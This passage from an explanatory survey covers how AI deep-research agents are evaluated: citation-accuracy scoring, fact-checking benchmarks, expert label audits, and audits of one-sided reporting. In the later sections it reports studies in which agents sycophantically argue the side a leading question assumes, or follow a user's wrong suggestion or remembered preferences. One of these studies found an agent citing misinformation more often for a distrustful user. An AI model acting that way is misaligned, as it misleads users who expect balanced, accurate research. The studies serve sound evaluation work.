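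The size of the fall is also uncertain. The paper gives no margins of error, and some of the percentages may come from only a few dozen citations. At 50 calls, for example, Opus 4.6 had 98.0% working links and a fact-check score of 61.2%, which would fit 48 and 30 out of 49 citations. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main comparison, where the commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls, but at most 37.2% in this experiment with a limit of 70 or more, so the choice of questions or settings presumably affects the score as well. Still, both models did worse with more searching, so a long search isn't a sign that the citations are sound.

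### How DeepResearch Bench scores citations

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, use 100 research tasks written by experts, half in Chinese and half in English. Their citation measure, called FACT, works as follows:

1. A model extracts each statement that has a citation, together with the address it cites.
2. If several statements cite the same page for exactly the same fact, the model keeps only one. Repeating a well-supported claim therefore doesn't raise the score.
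3. Software fetches the text of each page.
4. A model decides whether the text supports the statement, with only "support" and "not support" as options.

A report's accuracy is the fraction of its distinct pairs of statement and cited page in which the model finds that the page supports the statement. A report without citations scores zero. The benchmark's citation accuracy is the average of these scores over all 100 reports.

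Averaging the percentages of supported statements across reports gives a short report as much weight as a long one. Suppose one report makes two statements and the cited pages support both, while another makes 100 and the cited pages support 60. The average is 80%, although the pages support only 62 of the 102 statements, or 61%.

FACT also measures "effective citations", the average number of supported pairs per report. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* warns that this number depends on a report's length. In the 2025 results, Gemini had 111 effective citations per report and Perplexity had 31, but Perplexity's citation accuracy was higher (90.2% compared with 81.4%). OpenAI's agent had a citation accuracy of 78.0%.

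Those scores changed in a later version of the paper, even before the products changed. Papernotes' summary of that version, *DeepResearch Bench*, lists citation accuracies of 82.6% for Perplexity, 78.3% for Gemini and 75.0% for OpenAI. An open-source agent from LangChain, running on GPT-5, scored higher than all three on report quality, but its citation accuracy was only 32.9%.

The 2025 scores are out of date because both the agents and the graders have changed. In May 2026, *DeepResearch Bench*'s maintainers adopted GPT-5.5 to grade report quality and GPT-5.4 mini to grade citations, since Google was about to retire the previous quality grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put results from the old and new graders on separate leaderboards and planned to maintain only the new one from June, according to the project page.

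The LongCat report gives scores under the new quality grader from September 2026. Meituan, the company behind LongCat, ran the tests itself with the benchmark's official setup. The company didn't report FACT scores, so the table adds the report's citation scores from another benchmark, ResearchRubrics.

| Agent | Model | DeepResearch Bench, report quality | ResearchRubrics, citation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
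| LongCat | LongCat | 55.25 | 65.00 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.95 | 64.43 |
| Claude | Claude Opus 5 | 53.43 | 67.27 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.21 | 32.71 |

A quality score of 50 means the grader rated an agent's reports about as highly as reference reports that Gemini wrote in April 2025. LongCat's lead of 0.30 points over ChatGPT is too small to be meaningful. The ResearchRubrics scores measure how well the reports met experts' criteria for citations, not the share of claims that the cited pages support. Gemini's low score is still a reason to check its citations especially carefully.

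### Why scores from different benchmarks don't line up

An agent's citation score can differ greatly between benchmarks. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) introduced FINDER, which uses the DeepResearch Bench tasks with longer and more demanding instructions and also scores citations with FACT. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the highest citation accuracy, at 66.0%. Perplexity scored 5.25%, compared with 90.24% in the first version of *DeepResearch Bench*.

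The FINDER team thinks the harder instructions probably explain the low scores. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because Perplexity still had about 29 effective citations per report, compared with 31 before. At 5.25% accuracy, a typical report would need more than 500 cited statements to have 29 supported ones. Part of the gap probably comes from how the software processed the reports.

Benchmarks that use different measures are even harder to compare. Onweller and colleagues report 39% to 77% for commercial models, and DeepTRACE, an audit that also examines one-sidedness, reports 40% to 80% for the systems it tested. The similar ranges don't confirm each other, because the systems, questions, graders and counting rules all differ. In the invented report on the driving charge, changing only the counting rules raised the score from 33% to 86%.

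Two agents' citation scores are comparable only if both agents answered the same questions at about the same time and the same version of the grader scored them under the same rules. Anyone who quotes a citation score should therefore give the date, the grader, the denominator and the number of pages that nobody could open.

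## Checking whether the claims are true

A report with perfect citation accuracy can still mislead readers if the pages it cites are wrong or out of date. To find out whether a claim is true, a checker has to look for other evidence, including evidence the agent never found.

### What a citation check misses

Sometimes the cited page is wrong. One research report claimed that researchers had proposed training "reward models", which predict what people will prefer, specifically to grade long texts. The cited paper does describe an earlier study that way, but that study only used existing language models as graders. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own checking agent also accepted the claim, even though the agent searches well beyond a report's citations.

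*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with 15 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false version, and gave every version a page that supports it. One false claim was that drivers must change their engine oil every 3,000 miles, a rule that modern oils have made obsolete. The team then gradually replaced the true claims with false ones. DeepResearch Bench's citation score stayed near 100% even when every claim was false. The score from the team's own fact check, which searches the web, fell roughly in line with the rise in false claims.

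The test has only fifteen pairs, and some of the falsehoods, such as a flat Earth and staged Moon landings, are easy to refute with a search. The claims in one pair don't directly contradict each other, because the "false" version concerns the share of bitcoin transactions that involve illegal activity, while the "true" version concerns the share of all cryptocurrency volume. The result for the citation score still holds, because that score depends only on the cited page.

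Accurate pages can also become outdated. For each of 20 questions about fast-changing subjects, Ben Avraham and colleagues had an agent write one report with current information and two using only older pages. A model with web search then drew up a checklist of key facts for each question. The up-to-date reports, from December 2025, covered 79% of the checklist on average. Reports limited to pages from before January 2025 covered 45%, and those limited to pages from before January 2024 covered 22%.

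DeepResearch Bench's comprehensiveness score barely reflected the difference, at 50.0, 50.0 and 44.8. On a question about the current pope, it rated both outdated reports above the up-to-date one, although the outdated reports could not have mentioned the pope elected in May 2025. The checklist measures completeness more than truth, so part of the fall in its score reflects missing news rather than false statements.

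A citation check skips uncited claims, and Huang and colleagues point out that these are often conclusions drawn from several pages. For example, the claim "the new buses cleaned the air more than the driving charge did" depends on bus emissions, traffic counts and air readings. A checker has to verify all three and then decide whether the conclusion follows from them.

### How well experts check claims alone

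One way to check a report's claims is to ask experts which are true. Huang and colleagues tested how well this works with PhD students. Each student wrote research questions in a field where they had published, and agents from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project wrote reports to answer the questions. Each student then picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The team selected about 40 claims from each report, favouring those that were important or likely to be wrong.

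A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most contained an error the team had planted. In one, the team changed a rate of about one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In others, they swapped the sources of two findings or turned one cause among several into the "primary factor". The remaining tests were narrow claims the team had confirmed against their sources.

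The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They got 60.8% right.

Of the 143 hidden tests, 120 were planted errors, so the score mainly reflects how often the students noticed an error. The 39% error rate therefore isn't an estimate of how often experts are wrong about ordinary claims. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The students must have missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, depending on how they did on the 23 correct claims. The sample was also small, since 15 reports at three per student suggests that only five students took part. Even so, they were motivated specialists working on questions they had chosen, so a busy reader would probably miss more.

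### The audit procedure

Huang and colleagues then let checking agents challenge the experts' labels. Their procedure, called Audit-then-Score, works as follows:

1. Experts label the claims, which creates the first version of the benchmark.
2. A checking agent, called the challenger, labels the same claims.
3. Wherever it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own label with evidence and reasoning.
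4. An auditor compares the arguments for the two labels and accepts the change only if the challenger's case is stronger. In this experiment the experts audited the labels.
5. The accepted changes create a new version of the benchmark, and the challenger receives a score against that version.

The experts went through three audits, each with a stronger challenger. SmolAgents is an open-source agent, and DeepFact-Eval is the team's own.

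| Round | Challenger | Accuracy on hidden tests | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | About 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audits together took about half as much time as the original labelling. Auditing every dispute may not be necessary. In a simulation, accuracy reached 89.5% when experts audited a random 75% of disputes and 76.2% when they audited 25%.

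The experiment had no comparison group of experts who rechecked their own labels without an agent. Some of the improvement could therefore come from taking a second look, although that alone seems unlikely to explain a gain of 30 points.

### Whether the experts simply deferred to the agent

Experts who accept whatever a persuasive agent tells them would also become more accurate as the agents improved. Huang and colleagues tried to limit such deference by telling the experts that both their own labels and the agent's contained errors, and by not revealing how good each agent was. They also tracked what happened to each hidden test claim. Their totals match the first audit, in which SmolAgents was the challenger.

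| Before the audit | Share of hidden tests | Expert right after the audit | Expert wrong after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and agent both right | 44.8% | 44.8% | 0% |
| Only the expert right | 16.1% | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| Only the agent right | 28.0% | 22.4% | 5.6% |
| Both wrong | 11.2% | 0% | 11.2% |

When the agent challenged a correct label, the experts kept it about five times out of six. When the agent was right and the expert wrong, the expert changed the label four times out of five. Accepting all of the agent's labels would have given the experts an accuracy of about 73%, but they reached 80.4%, so they were weighing the arguments.

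This is good evidence that experts don't defer blindly to a mediocre agent. It is weaker evidence about the later audits, where the agents were stronger and presumably wrote more convincing explanations for their mistakes. Experts may also stop checking carefully once an agent has been right many times in a row.

The bottom row of the table shows a different limitation. When the expert and the agent make the same mistake, there is usually no dispute to audit, and the experts corrected none of these claims. A later challenger can expose the error only if it doesn't make the same mistake. The team plans to use agents as auditors for most future updates, but agents built on similar models may make the same mistakes. The team intends to bring experts back whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

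### DeepFact-Bench and the checking agents

The resulting benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, contains 944 claims from 20 reports in six fields. Of these, 323 from five computer science reports are for developing checkers, and 621 from the other 15 reports are for testing them. Each entry includes the original sentence, the full report as context, a label and the reasons for it. A sentence counts as unsupported if any part of it lacks support.

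Excluding the planted errors, 27.0% of the test claims were unsupported. The typical rate in these reports is probably lower, because the team selected claims that looked risky. Unlike in a citation check, a claim counts as supported here if evidence from any source backs it and no equally credible source contradicts it.

DeepFact-Eval checks a claim by first reading the whole report for context. It then plans several searches, summarises the documents it finds and uses follow-up questions to look in each document for details the summary may have left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can search once more before giving a verdict. The table compares it with earlier checkers on the test claims. All used GPT-4.1 unless the table names another model.

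| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it approved | Approved claims that were supported | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% | Not given |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |
| GPT Researcher, used as a checker | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% | Negligible |
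| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | Negligible |

Huang and colleagues reported at the language-technology conference ACL in July 2026 that, with GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval scored 14.3 percentage points higher than the best earlier research agent and 24.9 points higher than the best traditional fact-checker. The traditional checkers compare claims with short extracts from search results, and they often reject a claim because no single extract confirms it. They scored no higher than the roughly 60% a checker would get by approving every claim.

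GPT Researcher, by contrast, approved almost every supported claim, but also roughly three quarters of the unsupported ones. Giving it a larger search budget raised the cost to $0.28 per claim without improving accuracy. These figures suggest that GPT Researcher would miss most of the errors in another agent's report, but they don't measure the accuracy of its own reports.

DeepFact-Eval probably has an advantage because it was the challenger in two of the three audits, so some of the labels it is scored against rest on its own arguments. However, no other checker beat it on the hidden tests, whose answers never changed, so this advantage is unlikely to explain its whole lead. Cost is a bigger obstacle for most users. At $1.16 per claim, checking a report with 200 claims would cost $232, more than two thousand times the cost of an average GPT Researcher run.

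### Benchmarks that experts label only once

If a benchmark's labels are right 60.8% of the time, a perfect checker would agree with only 60.8% of them. A worse checker that made the same mistakes as the experts who wrote the labels could score higher. As checkers improve, a larger share of their apparent errors will be errors in the labels.

Huang and colleagues found signs of labeling errors in three older datasets. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 29 of 188 labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and in 12 of those cases the dataset's own evidence didn't justify its label. For example, SciFact marks as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind that label found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it found that a rare mutation was associated with roughly double the risk, though this result was statistically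 uncertain.

The agent disagreed with 90 of 200 specialist labels from ExpertQA. Experts reviewed 30 of these claims without seeing either verdict and agreed with the agent on 28. They could use language models, which may have biased them towards the agent's answer. The team also reviewed only disagreements, so its corrections could raise the agent's score but not lower it. Its revised estimate for SciFact, up from 84.6% to 94.7%, is therefore a best case.

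A single round of expert labelling may be enough for simple facts such as dates. For specialised claims, a benchmark should publish the evidence behind each label, let others challenge the labels and number its versions. Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, because the correct answers may have changed.

### Three ways to check a whole report

DeepFact tests the checkers. Three other projects check the reports themselves, but only two of them look for evidence that the report doesn't cite.

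| Method | Claims it checks | Evidence it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearchEval | Statements with checkable details such as numbers, dates, events or people, cited or not | Web search | 58.9% to 82.3% right for nine commercial systems |
| DREAM | The 30 claims most important to the question, cited or not | Web search for evidence on both sides | Scores of 44.6 to 58.2 out of 100 for three open-source agents |
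| DEER | Cited claims, plus uncited ones that depend on cited sentences elsewhere in the report | Pages that the report cites | 6.0 to 7.1 out of 10 for the information integrity of five research agents |

**DeepResearchEval** (Wang and colleagues) divides each report into segments and has an agent extract the checkable statements. The agent can search the web repeatedly before labelling each statement "Right", "Wrong" or "Unknown". Its labels matched those of four experts on 73% of 80 statements. Another expert, with help from GPT-5.2, reviewed 20 disagreements and judged the agent right in 70% of them. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that experts make many mistakes when they label alone, though here too the reviewer had a model's help.

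DREAM turns a claim such as "inflation dropped to 2%" into a neutral query such as "current inflation rate", because searching for the claim itself tends to find pages that repeat it. One pass through the results collects passages that support the claim, and another collects passages that contradict it. A model then weighs the two sets. This is a sensible precaution against confirming a popular error, but it can't help if every result repeats the error.

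The three agents that Ben Avraham and colleagues tested had very low citation scores, mostly because they gave no source for most of their claims or cited pages that didn't support what they wrote. LangChain's agent had the best citation score, at 15.9 out of 100, but the lowest factual score, at 44.6. The Smolagents agent scored 4.8 for citations and 58.2 for facts. A citation score is therefore a poor substitute for a fact check, although the agents used different models, so these results don't show that citing more makes an agent less accurate.

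*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checks uncited claims without a new search. Suppose a report cites a survey for an 18% fall in traffic and later adds, without a citation, that "the charge removed almost a fifth of the traffic". DEER links the later sentence to the earlier one and checks it against the survey. This could reveal that the survey never attributed the fall to the charge. But if the survey itself is wrong, DEER will count a claim that repeats the error as correct. The benchmark's "claim factuality" is therefore closer to citation accuracy than to truth.

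DEER also leaves out claims when it can't find a supporting citation in the report, so it may not check an invented fact that isn't linked to a source. Separate measures of how much evidence the report provides may still penalise it. Language models working without web search scored only 1.1 to 2.3 for information integrity, presumably because their reports offered little that DEER could check. Those scores don't mean most of their claims were false.

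### Claims with no settled answer

No search can establish today whether next year's air will be cleaner. For other claims, evidence exists but conflicts. One SciFact entry states that ADHD medication doesn't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. An older study found no increase, but according to Huang and colleagues, newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The newer studies cover a wider range of conditions, so they don't directly refute the claim, but a report that cited only the older study would falsely reassure readers.

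| Method | Forecasts and opinions | Conflicting or insufficient evidence | Effect of such evidence on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact | "None", and left out | "Inconclusive" | Counts as unsupported |
| DeepResearchEval | No separate label | "Unknown" if the evidence is insufficient | Counts against the report |
| DREAM | No separate label | "Partially supported" if mixed, "Unverifiable" if too weak | Half a point if mixed, left out if too weak |
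| DEER | Left out as non-verifiable | No separate label | None, if the cited page supports the claim |

Suppose two equally good studies disagree about whether the driving charge reduced fine particles, and a report states that it did, citing the study that found a reduction. Under these rules, the claim would probably fail in DeepFact, earn half a point in DREAM and pass in DEER. DeepResearchEval has no label for conflicting evidence, so the result there would depend on how its agent interpreted the two studies.

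How unsettled claims are counted can change a system's score considerably. The table uses Wang and colleagues' results for five of the nine systems, which wrote their reports in August and September 2025. The last column shows each score with "Unknown" statements excluded, as in DREAM.

| System | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Right, leaving out "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 82.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% | 95.5% |
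| Gemini | 76.6% | 4.8% | 18.6% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI | 76.2% | 5.9% | 17.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude | 60.7% | 10.8% | 28.5% | 85.0% |
| Perplexity | 58.9% | 14.8% | 26.2% | 79.9% |

Counting every "Unknown" as a failure penalizes an agent for true statements that are hard to confirm, while excluding Unknowns rewards it for claims that nobody can check, so it is better to publish all three shares.

Agents can also make unsettled claims easier to check by attributing them. A checker can't yet verify "Nitrogen dioxide will fall by another 5% next year" but can verify "The city expects nitrogen dioxide to fall by another 5% next year." Similarly, a checker can verify that two studies disagree about fine particles without deciding which is right.

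## Checking whether a report is one-sided

An agent can attribute every disputed claim correctly and still write a one-sided report. Checking each claim individually won't reveal this, because the bias comes from which claims the agent selected and how much weight it gave them.

### What objectivity can mean

People who call a report objective may have any of four properties in mind:

- It includes every serious position.
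- It weights the positions by the evidence for them.
- Its wording is neutral.
- Its confidence fits the evidence.

A report can include every position without giving each one equal space. On a disputed question such as "Should the city keep the driving charge?", a fair report would give the best arguments of supporters and opponents roughly equal space. The answer depends partly on how people weigh clean air against the cost of driving, and no measurement can settle that.

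Decades of research link heart and lung disease to long-term exposure to fine particles, so it is settled that this exposure harms health. If a report gave half its space to people who deny this, readers would think that experts were evenly split. A fair report would state that the exposure is harmful and express caution only about open questions, such as the size of the harm at very low concentrations.

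According to its disclaimer, GPT Researcher "will evenly explain diverse views". That aim suits the question about the charge but is wrong for the one about fine particles.

Benchmarks also differ in what they mean by objectivity. *DRACO* scores "objective tone" as part of presentation, along with format, readability and precise terminology. Presentation makes up an average of 5.6 of the 39.3 criteria per task. Perplexity's agent scored highest on the benchmark, which Perplexity also made, and got 90.3% for presentation, but a one-sided report in measured language could do just as well in that category. *DRACO* may reward some balance under analysis, where the criteria include identifying trade-offs.

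The DEER benchmark by Han and colleagues has a separate criterion, "Perspective Balance", for whether a report appropriately includes opposing views. *Super Research* comes closest to weighting by evidence. It checks whether a report's certainty and distribution of evidence match those in a reference map of the topic that experts and models built together. All 12 systems scored between 30 and 37 out of 100. Llama 3.3, which relied heavily on very few sources, scored only about five points below Gemini's research agent, so the measure may not distinguish well between systems.

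### How DeepTRACE works

*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, is the most detailed audit of one-sidedness. It used 303 questions, of which 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of controversies, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The debate questions are leading, for example "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

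The team put the questions to ordinary AI search services, which write a short answer from a few pages, and to research agents. *DeepTRACE* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, but its results describe the products as of 27 August 2025. The audit processes each answer as follows:

1. A model splits the answer into statements and marks those that help to answer the question.
2. For debate questions, a model sorts the statements into those that agree with the question's slant, those that disagree and those that are neutral. It also rates the confidence of the whole answer from 1 to 5.
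3. Software fetches the text of every listed source. About 15% of the addresses failed, and the team left those sources out of the calculations that needed their text.
4. The software builds a citation matrix, a grid with a row for each statement and a column for each source. A cell contains 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 otherwise.
5. A model fills in a second grid, the support matrix, with 1 wherever the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it.

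Suppose someone asks, "Why was the driving charge a success?" and the answer has three relevant statements and one introductory sentence. The table combines the two matrices.

| Statement | City's page | Traffic survey | Newspaper article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside nitrogen dioxide fell by 12%. | Cited, supports | | Supports |
| Traffic fell by 18%. | | Cited, supports | Supports |
| Some shops lost customers. | | Cited | |
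| Here is an overview of the results. | | | |

DeepTRACE calculates eight metrics. In the formulas below, C is the citation matrix, S is the support matrix, and C × S multiplies them cell by cell. The result has a 1 only where a statement cites a source that supports it.

| Metric | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | 1 unless the answer has statements on both sides | 0 |
| Overconfident answer | 1 if the answer is one-sided and its confidence is 5 | 0 |
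| Relevant statements | Relevant statements ÷ all statements | 3/4 |
| Uncited sources | Uncited sources ÷ listed sources | 1/3 |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ relevant statements | 1/3 |
| Source necessity | Fewest sources needed to support every supportable statement ÷ listed sources | 1/3 |
| Citation accuracy | Sum of C × S ÷ sum of C | 2/3 |
| Citation thoroughness | Sum of C × S ÷ sum of S | 2/4 |

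The paper's printed formula for uncited sources gives the share of sources that the answer cites, but its worked example uses the version given here. The paper computes source necessity with an algorithm for a related problem, minimum vertex cover, which can give a different number.

The example also shows how lenient the one-sidedness metric is. The answer counts as balanced because of a single statement against the charge, the remark about shops, which no source supports.

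To test the model's judgements, two people rated the confidence of 100 answers and checked whether the source supported the statement in 100 pairs of statement and source. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.72 for confidence and 0.62 for support, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report no such test of how the model sorted statements by side, and the one-sidedness scores depend on that sorting.

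### One-sidedness and confidence

The table gives the results for the debate questions. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of one-sided answers that also had the highest confidence rating.

| System | One-sided | Overconfident | One-sided answers with top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary AI search** | | | |
| You.com | 51.6% | 19.4% | 38% |
| Bing | 48.7% | 29.5% | 61% |
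| Perplexity | 83.4% | 81.6% | 98% |
| GPT-4.5 | 90.4% | 70.7% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 69.7% | 16.4% | 24% |
| **Research agents** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 28% |
| You.com | 63.1% | 19.6% | 31% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | 9% |
| Copilot Think Deeper (Bing) | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% | 14% |

You.com's other research agent, ARI, has a one-sidedness score of 0.0% and no overconfidence score. The paper's range for research agents excludes the 0.0%, so it may be a placeholder.

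Research modes were less overconfident overall but had no consistent effect on one-sidedness, which fell for Perplexity and GPT-5 and rose for You.com and Bing. Perplexity's research agent gave one-sided answers to 63.1% of the debate questions, but seldom in the most confident tone. A long report can include many phrases like "some studies suggest", which probably lower the confidence rating without adding any opposing arguments.

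The research mode accounts for only part of the change in tone. OpenAI's overconfidence rate had already fallen from 70.7% with GPT-4.5 to 16.4% with GPT-5 in ordinary search, and the research mode lowered it only to 15.2%.

The scores may also overstate how balanced research agents' reports are. GPT-5's research reports averaged 142 statements, and one opposing statement was enough for a report to count as balanced. A better measure would compare how much evidence the report gives for each side with how much exists.

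### Support and citations

The remaining metrics cover all 303 questions.

| System | Relevant statements | Uncited sources | Unsupported statements | Source necessity | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary AI search** | | | | | | |
| You.com | 75.5% | 1.1% | 30.8% | 69.0% | 68.3% | 24.4% |
| Bing | 79.3% | 36.2% | 23.1% | 50.4% | 65.8% | 20.5% |
| Perplexity | 82.0% | 8.4% | 31.6% | 68.9% | 49.0% | 23.0% |
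| GPT-4.5 | 85.4% | 0.0% | 47.0% | 67.3% | 39.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5 | 41.1% | 51.7% | 58.9% | 32.8% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
| **Research agents** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| You.com | 45.5% | 66.3% | 74.6% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| You.com ARI | 37.2% | 0.0% | 62.9% | 42.7% | 39.3% | 96.8% |
| Perplexity | 22.5% | 57.5% | 97.5% | 5.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper (Bing) | 13.2% | 32.6% | 90.2% | 31.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
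| Gemini | 12.4% | 14.5% | 53.6% | 33.1% | 50.3% | 27.1% |

The paper summarises citation accuracy as 40% to 80%. The 40% figure seems to come from Gemini, which scores 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in the text.

Some of the other figures are hard to believe. Perplexity's research reports had about 30 statements and six citations each. If 58% of the citations were accurate, a typical report had three or four accurate ones. But if 97.5% of the relevant statements were unsupported, most reports had no supported statements. For GPT-5 in both modes and for ARI, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100% before rounding, and nothing in the definitions explains why. These oddities suggest errors in the calculations, so the support figures are weak evidence about any one product. The one-sidedness scores don't depend on the support matrix.

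### How the question steers the plan

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5's research agent "why should we ban bottled water?" and then why we should not. Each report mostly argued for the side that the question assumed. The researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A more charitable reading is that a person who asks why something should be banned may want only the arguments for a ban. But a user who expects a research report to weigh both sides will be misled.

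GPT Researcher aims to generate questions that "collectively form an objective opinion", but they may all share an assumption in the user's question. If a user asks "Why was the driving charge a success?", the planner might generate questions about how far pollution and traffic fell, how the city spent the money, and which other cities have copied the idea. These all assume the charge succeeded. The same model generates every question from the same prompt, so adding more won't necessarily bring in the other side. A varied list can still help when the original question is neutral.

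A mistaken belief in the question can also affect the search. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents factual questions about fictional people and events, along with small collections of invented documents to search. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check.

The wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidence for the right answer also appeared less often in their search results, by 55.5 points for Luna and 41.0 for Sol. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 lost 15 to 22 points of accuracy, mostly in runs where they opened evidence against the suggestion and still answered wrongly. Xiao and Yu detected no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

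The search tool matched keywords, so a query containing the wrong name favoured documents about that name. A modern search engine would probably be less literal, so the effect might be smaller. Still, a user loses little by leaving the suspected answer out of the question. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments that found much more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions, and still more when they wrote in the first person.

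Even a neutral question can lead to a one-sided search if the first results lean one way. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the public Open Deep Research agent in pairs, giving both runs the same documents but putting the supporting evidence first in one and the opposing evidence first in the other. Both runs began with the same query, but by the fourth round the queries differed in 63.9% of the pairs and the series of selected documents differed in 75.0%.

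The team scored each document from −1 for strong opposition to +1 for strong support. After the agent had read two documents, their average score differed by 0.58 between the two orders, which could change a report's conclusion.

A method from Xiao and colleagues can correct for some of this. It predicts a score for every document in the collection, then adjusts the average using the documents the agent read, giving extra weight to those it was unlikely to pick. This reduced the gap between the two orders from 0.58 to 0.07. The method requires a known collection and a record of the probability of each choice, so a reader can't apply it to a commercial agent's report.

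### Political and commercial slant in sources

Agents also differ in which publishers they cite. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six recent OpenAI and Anthropic models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory.

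Hagar took up to the first three articles cited, subtracted the number of left-leaning ones from the number of right-leaning ones, and divided by the number of articles taken. All six models' citations leaned left, with average scores from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A score of −0.33 corresponds to one more left-leaning than right-leaning article among three. The scores don't prove political favouritism, because the ratings apply to publishers rather than individual articles and the models may have chosen some articles for their relevance or quality.

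What the agent remembered about the user also affected its answers. In some runs, Hagar added one sentence to its memory. Adding that the user liked a certain publisher made that publisher appear among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often. Adding that the user was a Republican moved the balance right by 0.125, and adding that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election moved it by about as much. With the sentence about distrust and the election, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misinformation article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%, though citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it. The OpenAI models never cited these articles.

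The slant can be to the left or the right. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) found that search engines mentioned far-right parties and politicians disproportionately often, especially in Europe, while the leanings of language models varied with the model, the language and the wording of the prompt. An agent that relies on a search engine could pick up bias from the search engine or from its own language model.

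Switching to another model may not make a report much less one-sided. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models chose news stories largely by source rather than content, and that different models had similar preferences. A report can also omit an important source. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined 287 answers from the web-search mode of an Icelandic public information service. None cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

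*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) concludes that AI summaries can make the news less slanted. This is some evidence in AI's favour, but research agents also have to choose which articles to read, which is a different task from toning down an article.

Commercial slant would matter most in reports that compare products or suppliers. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) describes a way to test for it by taking items that satisfy a request equally well and swapping only the names of their sources. If the agent's choice follows the name, the agent is responding to the source name rather than the content.

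### Searching for the other side

An agent can't present arguments it never found, so telling it to be balanced has a limited effect. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 210 contested questions by adding accurate documents that argued for only one side. On average, these made up 18.9% of the debate material on each topic.

The team either instructed the model to weigh both sides or set a quota, giving it two documents in favour of the proposal, two against and one neutral. A separate model scored each answer as +1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The table compares the average scores.

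| Method | Added documents in favour | Added documents against |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Quota only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The quota removed far more of the slant than the instruction did. But an average near zero doesn't prove that each answer was balanced, because one-sided answers in opposite directions cancel out. The system also searched only once per question and wrote three to five sentences, so the result may not apply to a research agent that plans dozens of searches.

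For a research agent, the nearest equivalent is a sub-question about the strongest evidence against the expected answer. In a small exploratory test, Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. When the user had made a wrong suggestion, the instruction raised accuracy by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 points for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary evidence more often but became 10.5 points less accurate, so a model may find contrary evidence without weighing it properly.

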